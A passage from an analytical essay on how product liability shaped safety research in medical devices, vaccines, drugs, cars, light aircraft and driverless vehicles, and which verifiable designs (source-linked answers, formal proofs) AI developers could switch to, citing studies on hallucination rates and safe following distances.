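Galasso and Luo used two imperfect measures of safety. They first searched the titles and abstracts of about 114,000 device patents for words such as "safe", "reliable", "error" and "failure", and classed the 6.6 percent that matched as safety patents. During a lawsuit, the share of safety patents in the affected technologies rose by about 1.7 percentage points, then returned to its earlier level when the suit ended. Keywords are a crude test, and the researchers had to match FDA device types to patent categories by hand.

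They also looked at what happened to patients. Among the problems later reported for each new device, the share involving injury or death was 21 percentage points lower if the firm introduced the device during a lawsuit, and 47 points lower if it did so afterwards. These shares can't be converted into a risk per patient without knowing how many patients used each device. For example, if a device causes 50 injuries and 50 harmless malfunctions, its serious share is 50 percent. If a later device also causes 50 injuries but 150 harmless malfunctions, the share falls to 25 percent although no patient is safer.

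The total number of serious reports also fell, which makes that explanation less likely. But doctors might have used the newer devices less often or avoided them for their sickest patients, either of which would reduce the number of injuries. Both measures indicate that safety improved, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how much.

### Direction and rate

Research moved toward safety where the people facing liability could reduce the risk. Hospitals could buy a better scanner, and device makers could work on a safer design. Doctors could buy protective tools, if Galasso and Luo are right about the damage caps. DuPont could only stop selling, and research fell by about a third at firms that depended on suppliers like it. For AI, this is a reason to place liability on whichever firm can change the design or choose a different one, and to be careful about extending it to every supplier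 with money.

Liability's effect on the rate of research depends on whether a firm faces the threat of a lawsuit or is already in one, a distinction Galasso and Luo make. Patenting fell when caps on damages reduced the threat to doctors, so the threat had probably been adding to research. Viscusi and Moore's study of manufacturers also suggests that liability increases research, except where liability costs are highest. Actual lawsuits did not reduce patenting but kept new products off the market for years. An AI developer might likewise study verifiable designs because it fears lawsuits, but delay releasing one after it is sued.

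The most dramatic change in research direction followed newspaper articles, while mass lawsuits raised the share of safety patents by less than two percentage points. These results measure different things, but they suggest that the law may steer research most strongly when it also changes what customers know and demand. Galasso and Luo add that the move toward safety may have drawn research away from technologies with unfamiliar risks, an effect they leave for future research to measure.

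## What did liability do to drug and vaccine research?

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, by Viscusi and Moore, was an early attempt to measure how liability affects research. It compared what manufacturers expected to pay for liability insurance with how much research they did. According to Galasso and Luo, the study covered large US manufacturers in several industries from 1980 to 1984. It estimates that, at the average level of liability cost, liability raised research intensity (research spending relative to sales) by 15 percent, for example from 2 percent of sales to 2.3 percent. The relationship turned negative only at very high liability costs.

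Liability costs were linked more strongly to research on products than to research on manufacturing processes. This fits with liability causing the research, because design-defect claims are about the product, whereas a company that had money to spare might have spent more on both. But the correlation is weak evidence of cause, because research may instead have raised liability costs. Companies that do more research launch more new products, and insurers may charge them more because those products have no accident record.

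Viscusi later became more critical of the courts. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*, published by the Cato Institute, he argues that courts make excessive and unpredictable awards and handle uncertain risks badly, and that liability therefore often blocks innovations that would reduce accidents.

Vaccines offer a better test of cause, because in 1986 Congress changed the liability rules for some of them and not for others.

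### The whooping-cough lawsuits

In the early 1980s, American children received a combined vaccine, DTP, against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (pertussis). The whooping-cough part contained whole killed bacteria and often caused fever and soreness. Some parents also blamed it for brain damage and began to sue. Kim, Demir and colleagues (2023) report in *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry* that lawsuits against three DTP makers rose from 4 in 1980 to 73 in 1984. Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019) quotes a calculation that plaintiffs claimed $1.3 billion in 1984, more than 20 times that year's DTP sales. Plaintiffs rarely collect everything they claim, but manufacturers have to plan for the possibility.

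Manufacturers also found the law hard to predict. Vaccine liability was a matter of state law, so the country potentially had 51 sets of rules, according to the National Academies' *Liability for the Production and Sale of Vaccines* (1985). *Regulation* magazine's *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985) criticizes two 1984 trial verdicts for resting on the theory that American vaccine policy should have been different, which meant that a company could follow official policy and still lose.

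At a congressional hearing in the mid-1980s, Representative Henry Waxman said the price of the DTP vaccine had risen 2,000 percent in two years. The manufacturer Lederle was charging $2.80 for a dose that cost 20 cents to make, according to the *Pink Sheet*, a drug-industry newsletter. Lederle told the hearing that liability costs accounted for 30 to 40 percent of sales, or roughly a dollar a dose. By 1986 it was charging $11.40 a dose.

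Lederle could raise its price because states required the vaccine for school and few competitors remained. By 1986 only two companies still made DTP, and the polio vaccine and the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine had one maker each. Besides lawsuits, Kim and colleagues cite rising production costs and the small market for vaccines compared with other drugs as reasons so few companies remained. For the companies that stayed, higher prices covered the cost of lawsuits without any change to the vaccine.

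### A fund in place of lawsuits

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 replaced most of these lawsuits with a no-fault fund, which pays people injured by a vaccine without requiring proof that anyone was careless. They must apply to the fund first and can sue the manufacturer only in limited circumstances. A tax on each dose pays for the fund. From 1988 to 1992 the tax was $4.56 on DTP but only 6 cents on the vaccine against diphtheria and tetanus alone, so the whooping-cough component accounted for nearly all of the DTP tax.

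Lederle cut its list price to $5.41, and the *Pink Sheet* reports that the company credited the fund and the fall in lawsuits. Even with the tax, a dose cost 13 percent less than in 1986.

In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, Finkelstein (2004) measured how research responded to the 1986 Act together with two later policies that enlarged the market for vaccines: a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, and a 1993 decision that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, would pay for flu vaccination. She used difference-in-differences to compare research on the six affected groups of vaccines with research on vaccines against 26 other diseases between 1983 and 1999.

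After a policy began, companies started about 1.2 more clinical trials a year for each affected vaccine than expected from the comparison group. The average before 1987 was about 0.5 a year. Approvals of new vaccines also rose, by 0.3 to 0.4 a year, but only once a policy had been in place for seven years.

Finkelstein found no clear increase in patents or animal studies, although her data on both were weaker. In the first three years, nearly all the extra trials came from companies that already sold vaccines. She infers that these companies already had workable candidates but had not thought them worth the cost of testing in people. The policies seem to have moved existing research toward the market more than they started new research.

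Finkelstein pooled three policies, so her main estimate does not isolate the effect of the change in liability. Kim and colleagues studied that change separately, using 25 types of vaccine from 1980 to 1995. They found that the 1986 Act raised output by about 4 million doses a year for each affected vaccine but had no clear effect on clinical trials, whereas wider Medicare coverage added about three trials a year. They suggest that the tax and the remaining risk of lawsuits offset some of the Act's benefit to manufacturers. They did not count trials of combination vaccines, so they may have missed part of the response.

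Finkelstein's yearly figures suggest another reason for the weak average effect. They give the following numbers of new trials per year for the vaccines that the Act covered, and for seven unaffected diseases that already had trials before 1987:

| | 1983–86 | 1987–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough | 0.50 | 2.85 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | 0.25 | 2.08 |
| Polio | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | 0.25 | 0.23 |
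| Seven unaffected diseases (average) | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Research on whooping-cough vaccines grew far more than research on the unaffected diseases, while polio and MMR research hardly changed. Research on diphtheria and tetanus vaccines also grew, but part of that growth is probably the same trials counted again. Companies often test these vaccines together with the whooping-cough vaccine, and Finkelstein generally counted a combined trial once for each disease.

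### Did the lawsuits produce a safer vaccine?

Finkelstein notes that very good vaccines already existed for three of the four groups that the Act covered. The exception was presumably whooping cough. The alternative to the old whooping cough vaccine was an acellular vaccine, which contains a few purified parts of the bacterium instead of the whole cell and causes less fever and soreness. This change of design is comparable to replacing an AI model's architecture rather than adding a filter. Japan adopted acellular vaccines in 1981. American regulators approved them for older children in 1991 and for infants in 1996.

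Lawsuits did put pressure on the old DTP vaccine design. In *Toner v. Lederle* (1986), a federal appeal, Lederle contested, among other things, a finding that it had designed the vaccine negligently.

But companies started no whooping-cough vaccine trials from 1985 to 1987, while lawsuits were increasing, and 14 from 1988 to 1990, as the Act removed most of the lawsuits. If lawsuits had been the main force behind the new vaccine, research should have grown before the Act and slowed after it. In Galasso and Luo's model, too, cutting H should weaken the case for a safer product.

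Manufacturers may have expected parents to sue over any whooping-cough vaccine, even a safer one, and waited until the law protected them. Or the lawsuits may have prompted the research, which reached human trials only after the Act had passed. Finkelstein's industry contacts said a new trial took 6 to 18 months to organize, so the first explanation fits the timing better if the vaccines were ready to test. In either case, Japan started early, so the basic design did not depend on American courts.

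The Act also weakened later incentives to improve vaccines. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the Act bars design-defect claims against makers of the vaccines it covers. Since 1997 the tax has been a standard 75 cents, so a company pays no less if its vaccine injures fewer people. Pressure to improve now comes from regulators and from large buyers, such as the federal government and hospitals, which Kim and colleagues say care a great deal about quality. A no-fault fund for AI injuries would have the same weakness unless developers with safer systems paid less into it.

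### Bendectin and contraceptives

Bendectin was the only prescription drug the FDA had approved for morning sickness. Women who had taken it during pregnancy sued its maker, Merrell Dow, over their children's birth defects, and the company withdrew it in 1983. *A Statistical Profile of Pharmaceutical Industry Liability, 1976-1989* (Viscusi, Moore and Albright, 1994) reports that Merrell Dow had not lost a case by then, but its legal costs almost equaled the drug's annual sales. To cover those costs from sales, the company would have had to nearly double the price without losing customers.

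The lawsuits continued after Merrell Dow withdrew Bendectin. Plaintiffs filed 1,319 federal cases against the company in 1985, and in 1986 it lost 11 cases, with verdicts averaging $7.1 million before any appeals. Yet large studies found no sign that Bendectin caused birth defects, and in 2013 the FDA approved a drug with the same two active ingredients.

A drug like this can attract so many lawsuits partly because so many people take it. About 3 percent of babies have a birth defect whether or not their mothers take any medicine. If a million women take a harmless drug during pregnancy, roughly 30,000 of them will have a baby with a birth defect, and some will reasonably suspect the drug. AI developers with hundreds of millions of users face a similar problem, because some users will come to harm soon after a conversation that did not contribute to it. But a record of the conversation may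 help settle what the system contributed, and a pill leaves no such record.

Contraceptives also have many healthy users, and some of the lawsuits over them concerned real injuries. The Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine device made by A.H. Robins, caused serious infections. About 195,000 people made claims, and the company set up a trust of almost $3 billion to pay them. G.D. Searle stopped producing its own intrauterine device, the Copper-7, after spending $1.5 million to defend four lawsuits filed in one year. A National Academy of Sciences panel judged in 1990 that the surge in liability costs had discouraged pharmaceutical innovation, especially in contraceptives, but it did not measure the effect as Finkelstein did.

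These cases were far from typical for the industry. Viscusi and colleagues calculate that federal court awards against drug companies peaked in 1986 at 0.05 percent of sales. That figure leaves out state court awards, settlements and legal fees, but even a total many times larger would have been a small cost for the industry as a whole. However, companies decide product by product, and a few products faced most of the lawsuits, so liability can remove particular drugs from the market even when its average cost across the industry is small.

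### When companies leave instead of redesigning

If companies in the simple model could also withdraw a product, the model could produce the rise and fall in research that Viscusi and Moore found.

Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from a vaccine before liability costs. Four-fifths of those costs come from illnesses the vaccine did not cause, and the rest come from injuries it caused. A safer version that earned the same but prevented all those injuries would cut liability costs by a fifth.

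| Liability cost of old vaccine ($ million a year) | Profit from old vaccine | Profit from safer vaccine | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | 0 |

The reward for developing the safer vaccine grows with liability until the old vaccine stops making money. At $15 million, even the safer vaccine would lose $2 million a year, so the company would leave the market and gain nothing from the research.

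More accurate courts would change the result. If they dismissed the unfounded claims at no cost to the company, the old vaccine's liability would fall from $15 million to $3 million and the safer vaccine's would fall to zero. The company would stay in the market and gain $3 million a year by switching, more than in any row of the table. Merrell Dow had no safer design to switch to, because a redesign cannot prevent injuries that the original drug did not cause. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a Bendectin case decided ten years after the drug left the market, the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it.

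Profit margins also matter. Lederle kept making DTP because buyers would pay several times the old price. If a company can't raise its price like that, it may drop a low-margin product at a level of liability that would lead the maker of a more profitable one to redesign it.

Drug approval rules further slow redesign. Finkelstein reports that a new vaccine takes seven to eight years from its first human trial to approval, that only about 40 percent succeed, and that each new trial represents an expected investment of about $16 million. A manufacturer facing a wave of lawsuits cannot change its product in time to avoid them. Many AI developers can release a modified system within weeks, although a new architecture takes much longer.

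Regulatory approval also reduces how much liability can add to safety. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell argue that regulation and the fear of losing customers often lead companies to make safer products even without lawsuits, so the benefits of product liability may well be smaller than its costs. The argument is strong for vaccines, which go through years of testing before sale and have expert buyers. It is weaker for most AI systems, which reach the market without a comparable review and whose buyers often cannot tell which system is safer.

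## What did liability do to cars, light aircraft and driverless vehicles?

Cars are a good test of whether lawsuits add anything to regulation and customer demand, because carmakers face strong pressure from all three. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) base their doubts about product liability partly on John Graham's research in *The Liability Maze* (1991), edited by Peter Huber and Robert Litan. Graham analysed US road deaths from 1950 to 1988 and found that product liability had essentially no effect on them.

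That does not rule out a modest benefit. About 45,000 people a year died on American roads in the late 1980s, so a design change that saved 450 lives a year would have cut the total by only 1 percent. Road deaths were also falling for other reasons. According to Viscusi's essay for the Cato Institute, the death rate fell from 21.65 per 100 million miles in 1923 to 1.33 in 2008, with no apparent relation to surges in liability costs.

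### Five safety problems in cars

Graham also studied five problems: the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, Ford transmissions, the Jeep CJ's roll bar, airbags and seat belts, and all-terrain vehicles. He found that manufacturers in these cases acted mainly because they wanted to protect their reputation with customers and because regulators pressed them.

The Ford Pinto's fuel tank could explode in a crash. After wide publicity, the federal road-safety agency opened an investigation, and stricter fuel-tank standards took effect in 1977. Ford also modified older Pintos that the new standards did not cover, because it was more concerned about its reputation than about the risk that plaintiffs might present the change as an admission of guilt. Fear of that risk seems to have delayed new medical devices.

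Graham did not consider liability necessary for any of the improvements, because other pressures would eventually have produced them. But he thought it might have been sufficient for some, or at least have hastened them. If a feature saves 100 lives a year and lawsuits bring it forward by three years, they save 300 lives, even though the design would have ended up the same.

Lawsuits also worked indirectly, through publicity. A review of *The Liability Maze* by FEE, a free-market foundation, quotes Graham's view that liability often contributes most to safety through bad publicity, which reduces demand. Garber and Adams (1998), in *Product and Stock Market Responses to Automotive Product Liability Verdicts*, describe a typical chain of events in which injured people sue, a large award attracts reporters, campaigners press the regulator to investigate, the maker recalls the vehicle, and sales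 fall. They warn that the best-known cases are unusual, and that it is often hard to tell how much of the fall in sales the lawsuits caused.

Bad publicity can also hurt sales of a design that is not at fault. In 1986 the television programme *60 Minutes* reported claims that the Audi 5000 could accelerate by itself. Sales collapsed, and Murray Mackay, another contributor to *The Liability Maze*, called the car "a financial disaster for the manufacturer". Federal investigators later concluded that most of the drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Audi nevertheless added a lock that kept the car in park until the driver pressed the brake, which made that mistake less likely.

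Engineers tended to remember the suits that seemed absurd to them, but in one of those cases the jury identified a cheap and useful design change before the regulator did. Castaing describes the case in *The Effects of Product Liability on Automotive Engineering Practice*. A woman locked herself in the trunk of her car, changed her mind, and waited nine days to be found. The jury agreed with her that the carmaker was negligent because the trunk had no release inside. Federal rules have required one in new cars since 2001, after several children died in trunks.

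### Aircraft more than 18 years old

Light aircraft are an example of lawmakers reducing liability. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 protects manufacturers from most lawsuits over planes that have fewer than 20 seats and do not fly scheduled services, once the planes are 18 years old. Before the act, manufacturers were still defending suits over planes they had sold in the 1950s and 1960s. The industry's spending on claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, while annual sales fell from about 18,000 planes in 1978 to 928 in 1994.

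The higher spending does not seem to have made flying safer. Polinsky and Shavell cite Robert Martin's finding that the fatal accident rate fell steeply from 1950 to 1969, before strict liability applied, and more slowly from 1970 to 1989. Progress might have slowed anyway as engineers ran out of easy improvements. But Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, argue that liability made flying more dangerous. They say it cut sales of new planes by 90 percent, so owners kept flying old ones, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Recession and expensive fuel also hurt sales in the early 1980s, so liability probably does not explain the whole fall in sales.

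Higher prices also led more people to build their own planes, which crash more often than factory-built ones. Companies that sold kits had a legal reason to encourage this. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) explains that a customer who assembles a plane becomes its manufacturer, which shields the kit company from most claims about faulty construction and some about design. Liability therefore moved part of the industry's production from factories to home builders with few assets and little experience.

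Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year limit to study the owners. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the harm. A change in liability usually affects both the product and its users, which makes the two effects hard to separate. But a manufacturer cannot redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago. Any change in accidents when a plane passes that age should therefore come from the people who own and fly it, as Tabarrok points out in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

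They estimate that ending the manufacturer's liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6 percent. In an explanation quoted by Mother Jones (2013), they say that owners retired older planes, flew less at night, wore seat belts more and filed more flight plans. Pilots responded to a change in who could be sued even though they already risked their own lives in every crash. For AI, the result is a reason to leave some liability with deployers who can check an answer or decline to use it, but it is not evidence that developers would design better systems if they were liable for less.

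The Act had a limited effect on new designs. Cessna kept its promise to build propeller planes again if Congress changed the law, but they were updated versions of models from the 1950s and 1960s. The industry's output stayed well below its 1970s level. The most notable new safety design, a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft to the ground, was standard on planes from Cirrus, a young company with no old fleet to defend in court.

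The timing of the protection helps to explain this. For a plane designed today, the Act removes only the liability that arises after 18 years. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a dollar of liability 18 years away has a present value of about 18 cents. For planes already more than 18 years old, the Act removed most of the liability immediately. It therefore helped companies with many old designs far more than it rewarded companies for new ones.

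### A following distance that a computer can check

Driverless vehicles shift responsibility in the other direction, from the user to the manufacturer. A federal survey attributed more than 93 percent of the crashes it analysed to drivers. Galasso and Luo expect that if a computer is driving, lawsuits over such crashes will focus on the product's design instead of the driver's conduct.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, tried to define careful driving so that a computer could follow the definition and others could check that it had. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* presents their rule set, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law. RSS covers five commonsense rules: do not hit a car from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take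 the right of way when others fail to give it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The model does not promise that a car will never crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it. It aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash. For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

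d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

or zero if that is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ that of the front car. The rear car's response time is ρ, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. It must then brake at a rate of at least b, on the assumption that the front car brakes no harder than B. The first three terms give the distance that the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance that the front car travels while stopping.

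Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. These values are invented for illustration. The safe gap is then

15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 56.25 = 55.1 metres

A gap below 55.1 metres is unsafe, and the rear car must start braking within half a second. A proof by induction shows that this prevents a rear-end collision. The car starts at a safe distance. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the required braking avoids a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. A checker therefore does not have to predict the whole journey. It can also compare the car with each nearby vehicle separately and apply the strictest limit.

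Investigators can use the same definitions to assign blame. From a record of speeds and distances, they can find the moment when the gap became unsafe and see which car failed to respond as the rules required. Without such rules, a court would have to decide afterwards what a careful driver would have done.

But the guarantee depends on the assumptions. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops about 11 metres sooner, and a rear car that followed every rule could still hit it. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would be safer, but it would require a gap of 111 metres, which would block traffic. A rear car that committed to braking at 7 rather than 5 could follow at 28 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values, because the values determine how much risk drivers may reasonably impose on each other.

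### Did other companies adopt it?

Mobileye built RSS into its own driving systems, and Baidu added it to Apollo, its open-source driving software. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published a standard on the assumptions that such safety models should make about other road users, but it did not set numerical values for them. RSS has influenced how engineers describe safe driving, but it has not become a legal test that every driverless car must pass.

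Researchers have also checked parts of RSS independently. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the rules for cars travelling along a lane and used a theorem prover to show that cars obeying them do not collide. The researchers then converted the model into Python code in steps that preserve the proof. They could also use monitors derived from the model to check simulated cars, and trace any violation back to the model. In *Vision Zero* (2019), the creators of RSS adapted the rules to preventive braking in human-driven cars.

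The main alternative is a system that learns to drive end to end, turning camera images directly into steering and braking. Tesla's recent software largely works this way. A learned system can handle situations that nobody wrote rules for, but people cannot read the rules it has learned. RSS can be combined with such a system because it does not depend on how the planner works. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, cites work on "simplex" designs, in which a simple trusted controller takes over when a complex one is about to do something unsafe.

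Such a checker is an end-of-pipe fix, though an unusually strong one, and it depends on accurate positions for the other cars. An end-to-end system may never calculate the distance to the car ahead, in which case the checker needs its own sensing. A proof that assumes a gap of 60 metres doesn't guarantee safety if the real gap is 30. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent sensing systems. If each makes a dangerous error about once in 32,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both will do so in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But fog or glare could cause errors in both at once, which would make joint errors far more common than calculated.

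No one can yet say which approach prevents more crashes. US crash reports list the company and the vehicle but not the planning method, so researchers cannot use them to isolate the effect of a checker.

### How liability could delay a safer car

RSS could also help a court decide whether a driverless car was safe enough, and economic modelling suggests that the standard matters a good deal. *Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2022) models a single company that invests in the safety of a driverless car and chooses when to launch it. In the model, making the company strictly liable for a larger share of the damage leads to a safer car in the long run but reduces early investment in safety and delays the launch.

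Liability causes the delay by making each car more expensive to sell. The company launches later and sells fewer cars at first, so an early safety improvement saves it less. Once sales are large, the same improvement saves it more, so the company invests more. In the working-paper version, Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020) fitted the model to the US car market. The technology was safest with no additional liability for the first 8 years, and became safest under the highest share they examined, 29 percent, only after 20 years. Above 29 percent, the company never developed the car.

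Negligence did better in the model. If the company pays for all harm until its car meets a safety standard and for none afterwards, it has a strong reason to reach the standard quickly. Their formulas give these accident rates for the first cars on sale:

| | Accidents per 100 cars a year |
|---|---|
| Driverless, no additional liability | 12 |
| Driverless, strict liability for 29% of damage | 9 |
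| Driverless, best negligence standard | 8.5 |
| Conventional car | 7.4 |

The best negligence standard lets driverless cars go on sale while they are still about 15 percent more accident-prone than conventional ones, because early sales pay for later improvements. That might be hard to defend to the people these cars injure. As in the pollution models, negligence also gives manufacturers no incentive to exceed the legal standard. Once the car meets such a standard, its long-run safety is the same as it would be with no additional liability.

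The 29 percent figure is not a forecast. Dawid and Muehlheusser chose the cost of safety research so that some level of liability would stop development, and the company in their model has no rival that might launch first. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, launched even though it builds its driving system and runs the service, and so has no driver or car owner to share the cost of a crash with. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, and the effect would probably matter most for a company without a wealthy parent.

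### Tesla's verdict and what followed

Some driving systems require a person to watch the road, which makes responsibility harder to divide. In April 2019 a Tesla driver in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and reached for it while Autopilot was steering. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her companion. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the blame to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

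The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot operate on roads it was not designed for, and that its marketing encouraged drivers to trust it too much. Galasso and Luo had noted that drivers may find it harder to stay alert when they are not actively driving. Tesla said it did not have important data from the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered them from the car's computer.

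In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as standard on new cars in the United States. The verdict may have contributed, but a regulator had a more direct influence. A California judge had found Tesla's use of the name misleading, and the state was threatening to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars. Tesla also had a commercial reason, since drivers who wanted automatic steering now had to pay for its more advanced system. The change affected what Tesla sold and how it described it, but did not make the driving software easier for an outsider to check. As in Graham's case studies, the lawsuit's effect is hard to separate from the effects of the regulator and the market.

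Other carmakers have accepted liability voluntarily. Volvo said in 2015 that it would take full responsibility whenever one of its cars was driving itself, and Mercedes-Benz made a similar promise for Drive Pilot, which it launched in Germany in 2022. In 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to pay for damage that its automatic parking causes in China. Drive Pilot works only on certain motorways and below a set speed, and automatic parking happens at walking pace. These companies limited the conditions in which their systems operate, which lowers the risk and makes it easier to verify that the systems can handle those conditions.

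### Waymo's record

Waymo's evidence for safety is mainly statistical. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, November 2026).

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that miles driven could not prove a car safe. They estimated that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, or 30 million miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. Waymo has driven nine times that far, and injuries are much more common than deaths, so its record is strong evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a car a thousand times safer, which would take 30 billion miles to demonstrate, over 100 times Waymo's total. They also objected that any change to the software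 could introduce a new fault, so miles driven before a change may be weak evidence that the new version is safe.

Waymo's problems on freeways illustrate this gap. On November 11, 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued its city service. By November 30 it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

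Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Without an injury there was almost nothing to sue over, so action was left to the regulator. A following-distance check would probably not have helped either, because a car can keep a safe gap from every vehicle around it while driving into a closed lane. A checker would need a rule about lane closures to catch that error, and a reliable way to recognise a closure from cones, signs or a police officer's gestures.

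## Which verifiable designs could AI developers switch to, and at what cost?

After 2009, scanner makers could switch to a low-dose method, but DuPont had no way to make the jaw implant safer. An AI developer facing higher liability costs would also need an alternative design that causes fewer injuries, does the job customers want and doesn't cost too much.

### Answers tied to documents

Retrieval-grounded systems are the easiest to switch to, because companies already sell many of them. In advance, software splits a collection of documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When someone asks a question, the system converts it in the same way and picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. A language model then receives the question and the passages, writes an answer, and links its statements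 to the passages.

A reader can check the answer against the passages the system retrieved, but errors remain. The system may retrieve the wrong document, such as last year's refund policy, or misstate the right one. It may also miss a relevant document, which readers will rarely notice because they have no passage from it to check.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested legal research tools as they stood in 2024, asking each more than 200 legal questions. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. GPT-4, which had no retrieval, hallucinated on 43 percent of the questions, compared with 33 percent for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and 17 percent for Lexis+ AI. In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws. That test comes from a real case that the Supreme Court overruled in 2022, so a reader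 who opened the case would have found the test there.

Although both products are retrieval-grounded, they would need different amounts of liability to be worth developing. In the earlier worked example, the opaque system had a 0.10 chance of causing an injury, and the verifiable design earned 0.05 less. If injuries fell in proportion to the hallucination rates, a tool like Lexis+ AI would have a risk of about 0.04, and research on it would start once H, the expected cost of an injury, passed 0.83. A tool like Westlaw's would have a risk of about 0.077, so H would have to pass 2.15, more than twice as much.

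Later tests on other subjects also found many bad citations. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) tested medical answers with a tool they built, SourceCheckup. When GPT-4o could search the web, its sources failed to support about 30 percent of its individual statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. In a study published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31 percent of about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The models of 2026 make fewer mistakes on most tests, so current rates are probably lower, but in 2025 a developer could not have promised a court that a cited source supported the statement linked to it.

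How much risk a link removes depends on how often readers check it and how many errors they catch. Suppose that 170 of 1,000 answers are wrong. If readers check half of the answers and catch four out of five errors in those, they still miss 102 wrong answers.

That checking is also the main cost. Retrieval itself is cheap because it adds only a search and a longer prompt. But if an answer cites ten sources and each takes three minutes to read, a lawyer spends half an hour checking them, which may be more time than the tool saved. Software can do some of this work. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 to check whether sources supported statements, and its results matched the judgments of a panel of doctors 88 percent of the time, which is good enough to pick out doubtful answers for a person to read.

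Retrieval also makes a system somewhat less capable. Ask Practical Law AI, another tool in the legal study, draws on a limited collection of expert-written guides and gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent of the questions. Retrieval works well for questions that somebody has already answered in writing, but it helps much less with planning a project or negotiating a price.

Customers may not reward better citations, either. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, tested four search chatbots and found that the answers people rated as more fluent and useful tended to have less accurate citations. A developer that improved its citations but made its answers less fluent might therefore lose sales, unless buyers had another reason to care about the sources, such as their own liability.

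### Proofs about software

Formal verification removes the need for a reader to check each output, at least for the properties in the specification. It requires the specification, a mathematical model of how the program runs, and a proof that software can check. The model is necessary because the proof is about the program as the model describes it.

Suppose an AI system writes a program that sets a child's dose of a drug at 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, up to a maximum of 1,000 milligrams. The specification might require that the dose never exceed 1,000 milligrams. The proof has two cases. If 15 times the weight is at most 1,000, the program returns that number, which is within the limit. Otherwise, it returns 1,000, which is also within the limit. These cases cover every possible weight, while a tester could try only some of them.

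The specification is too weak, though, since a program that always returned zero would satisfy it. A second condition could require at least 10 milligrams per kilogram until the dose reaches the maximum. Even then, if a nurse enters a 20-kilogram child's weight in pounds, the program will return about 660 milligrams instead of 300, and both proofs will still be valid.

Errors of this sort can be hard to see when an AI system writes both the specification and the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which an AI tool had to translate a deliberately false claim into formal logic: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9.) The tool restricted x to whole numbers. No whole number makes 3ˣ equal 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable.

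### How cheap have proofs become?

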